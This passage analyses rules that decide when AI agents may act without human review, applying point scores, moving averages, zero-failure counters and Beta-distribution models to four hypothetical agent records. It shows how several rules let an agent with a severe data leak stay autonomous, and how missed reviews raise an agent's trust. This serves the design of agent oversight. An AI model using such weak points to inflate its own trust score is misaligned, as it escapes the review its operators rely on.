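C's tier under AWS's rule depends on the unpublished safety floor. If one breach in the last 50 actions lowers the safety mark to 98, C scores 99.6 overall and stays autonomous unless the floor is above 98. AWS also doesn't specify how many tiers an agent loses when its safety mark falls below the floor.

D gets more freedom if its reviewers miss its mistakes, because rejected actions can lower its safety mark as well as its accuracy mark. Any 50 consecutive actions include five minor failures. If employees miss all five, only the accuracy mark falls, to 90, which gives a total of 97.5 and lets D enter the autonomous tier. If employees reject all five when D proposes them, the 10% rejection rate also limits the safety mark to 90. The total is then 95.5, just below the 96 required, so D stays in the trusted tier.

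### How different records reach the same score

Under the Rust rule, B reaches the cap of 1,000 points after 50 actions, and its other 250 actions add nothing. C then loses 50 points for its breach, which five clean actions would restore. D gains 90 points and loses 50 in every ten actions, so it reaches the cap within 120 actions. If its last action is a failure, it ends with 950 points, the same as C and a new agent with 45 clean actions. A score of 950 can therefore reflect a short clean record, frequent small mistakes or a recent severe breach.

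The moving average isn't much stricter with C. The code in Microsoft's *reward_support.rs* weights the measures equally, which gives C 980 points instead of 975. But each measure starts at 50 out of 100 when the software records its first signal. If the breach is the first security event on record, the security mark falls from 50 to 45 and the total is 890, which puts C one tier lower. C's tier can therefore depend on whether the operator logged all the uneventful security checks.

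If all marks start full under the weighted sum in Microsoft's calibration guide, a breach that counts as one policy violation leaves C with 982.5 points. D's 30 failed tasks reduce its task mark to zero and its total to 750. This rule separates the two agents, but it ranks C, which had the severe breach, much higher.

SAFEFLOW counts only the last 100 operations. Using the full records instead would give means of 0.917, 0.997, 0.993 and 0.897. Each is on the same side of the 0.98 threshold as the agent's mean over the last 100 operations, so C would still qualify for promotion right after its demotion.

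The zero-failure rule rejects C because any failure resets the counter. A $40 mistake would have reset it just as the leak did, and in either case C could act alone again after 149 clean actions. In Taneja and Weber's software, the counter covers only one class of action. If the leak and refunds are in different classes, C's refund counter stays at 300 and C keeps its permission to issue refunds.

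D never has more than nine clean actions in a row, so it would fail even a rule of ten approvals, but only because its failures are evenly spaced. If they occurred at random at the same rate, D would get ten clean actions in a row after about 19 actions on average.

The cost rule rejects all four agents because none has anything like 4,999 clean actions. It can still compare them, by showing the largest loss for which each could act alone:

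| Record | Largest loss per failure |
|---|---|
| A | $24 |
| B | $604 |
| C | $303 |
| D | $19 |

This comparison has the same flaw as the Rust score. Right after a severe breach, C may act alone with up to $303 at stake, far more than A or D may, because the Beta model counts the breach as one ordinary failure.

### Separate models for ordinary and severe failures

The retailer can avoid this by estimating two failure rates, each with its own Beta distribution. The expected loss per action is then

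minor failure rate × $40 + severe failure rate × $10,000

Agent C committed one severe breach in 301 actions, so with a uniform prior, the severe model's mean breach rate is 2/303, or about 0.7%. At that rate, the retailer should expect six or seven severe breaches in the next 1,000 actions, costing about $66,000 in total.

| Record | Mean minor failure rate | Mean severe failure rate | Expected loss, uniform priors | Expected loss, informed prior for severe failures |
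|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3% | 8.3% | $837 | $4.33 |
| B | 0.33% | 0.33% | $33 | $1.10 |
| C | 0.33% | 0.66% | $66 | $2.07 |
| D | 10.3% | 0.33% | $37 | $5.08 |

The failure rates in the table use uniform priors. C now has twice B's expected loss, and D has only slightly more than B. But a uniform prior for severe failures implies that half of a new agent's actions would cause one, which is unrealistic. The last column instead uses a Beta(1, 9,999) prior for the severe failure rate, which has a mean of 1 in 10,000 and carries the weight of 10,000 trials. With that prior, only B's expected loss is below the $2 cost of a review.

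C's expected loss is seven cents over the limit, so its result depends on how much weight the retailer gives that prior. If the prior has the same mean but the weight of only 1,000 trials, C's expected loss is $8.59. If it has the weight of more than about 10,900 trials, C may continue alone. The retailer would do better to suspend C and find out what caused the breach than to argue over the prior's weight.

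The two models also treat minor and severe failures as unrelated, so D's 30 minor mistakes don't raise its estimated rate of severe failures. If agents that make more minor mistakes also have more severe failures, the estimate of D's expected loss is too low.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An average can hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They calculate safety separately by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

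This formula still rates C as safer than D. If each action counts as a task, C's safety score is 1 − (1/301 × 1), or 0.997. If D's failures count as low-severity violations, its score is 1 − (0.1 × 0.25), or 0.975. On this scale, a severe violation is only four times as bad as a minor one, while the retailer's losses differ by a factor of 250. Rabanser and colleagues also report severity separately, and C scores worse on that measure, with 0 compared with D's 0.75.

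Another approach is to keep one Beta model but count each failure several times. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) multiplies failures by a penalty the designer chooses. With a penalty of 3, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time ends up with a trust of 0.75. This number no longer estimates how often the agent succeeds, so the penalty works like the points in a trust score.

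The breach would have to count as six failures to bring C's mean over its full record below 0.98. Counting every failure six times would reduce D's mean to 60%, although 90% of its actions succeed. Nipu and colleagues also keep separate estimates for five aspects of trust and can require a minimum for each. That is closer to the two-model approach, because a good record on one aspect can't offset a low estimate on another.

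### Changing the points

Operators can change the starting score, the reward and the penalty in the Rust rule, but not the cap or the tier limits. A test in Microsoft's code uses a penalty of 300 points instead of 50. The table shows how different penalties affect C and D, assuming D fails on every tenth action.

| Penalty per failure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950, verified partner | 950, verified partner |
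| 80 | 920, verified partner | 800, trusted |
| 90 | 910, verified partner | 500, standard |
| 100 | 900, verified partner | 200, untrusted |
| 300 | 700, trusted | 0, untrusted |

Raising the penalty from 80 to 100 points takes D from having access to sensitive data to having almost no permissions. D earns exactly 90 points between failures, so its score rises over time if the penalty is smaller than that and falls if it is larger.

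No single penalty for all failures can put C below D in this example. D's last action is a failure, which subtracts the penalty from a score of at most 1,000, and C loses the same penalty from a score of exactly 1,000. To treat C's severe breach as worse, the operator needs a larger penalty for severe failures or a hard gate.

A's result depends on the reward. If each success earned 20 points instead of 10, A would have 700 points after ten actions and be "trusted".

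### Changing the prior

The next table shows the mean failure rate for each full record under three priors, again counting C's breach as one ordinary failure.

| Prior for the failure rate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.3% | 0.33% | 0.66% | 10.3% |
| Jeffreys | 4.5% | 0.17% | 0.50% | 10.1% |
| Mean of 2%, weight of 50 trials | 1.7% | 0.29% | 0.57% | 8.9% |

If an agent may act alone when its mean failure rate is below 2%, only A's result depends on which of the three priors is used. With the last prior, A would pass after a single clean action, so its permission comes almost entirely from the prior. The other three records are long enough to outweigh all three priors. For D to pass, the retailer would need a much stronger prior, such as one with a mean of 1% and the weight of more than 2,400 trials.

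In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) make this kind of check part of their method. They tested agents that extract hazard warnings from pages about chemicals, and calculated the failure rate under 32 settings of the prior. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had no failures in 20 runs on pages with one warning, but its estimated mean failure rate ranged from 0.1% to 7.6%, depending on the prior. On pages with several warnings, it had no failures in 70 runs, and the range narrowed to between 0.03% and 2.6%.

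A wide range means the operator needs more evidence before relying on the estimate. But a narrow range can mislead if the runs aren't independent. Tunctürk and colleagues used only nine chemicals and ran each ten times. When they counted each chemical once, rather than each run, the top of GPT-5-mini's overall range rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

B's permission under the zero-failure rule has the same weakness. At a tolerance of 1%, the rule requires 299 clean actions, so B, with 300, would still pass. But if those 300 were 30 batches of ten near-identical refunds, they would count as only about 30 independent successes, too few even at a tolerance of 2%.
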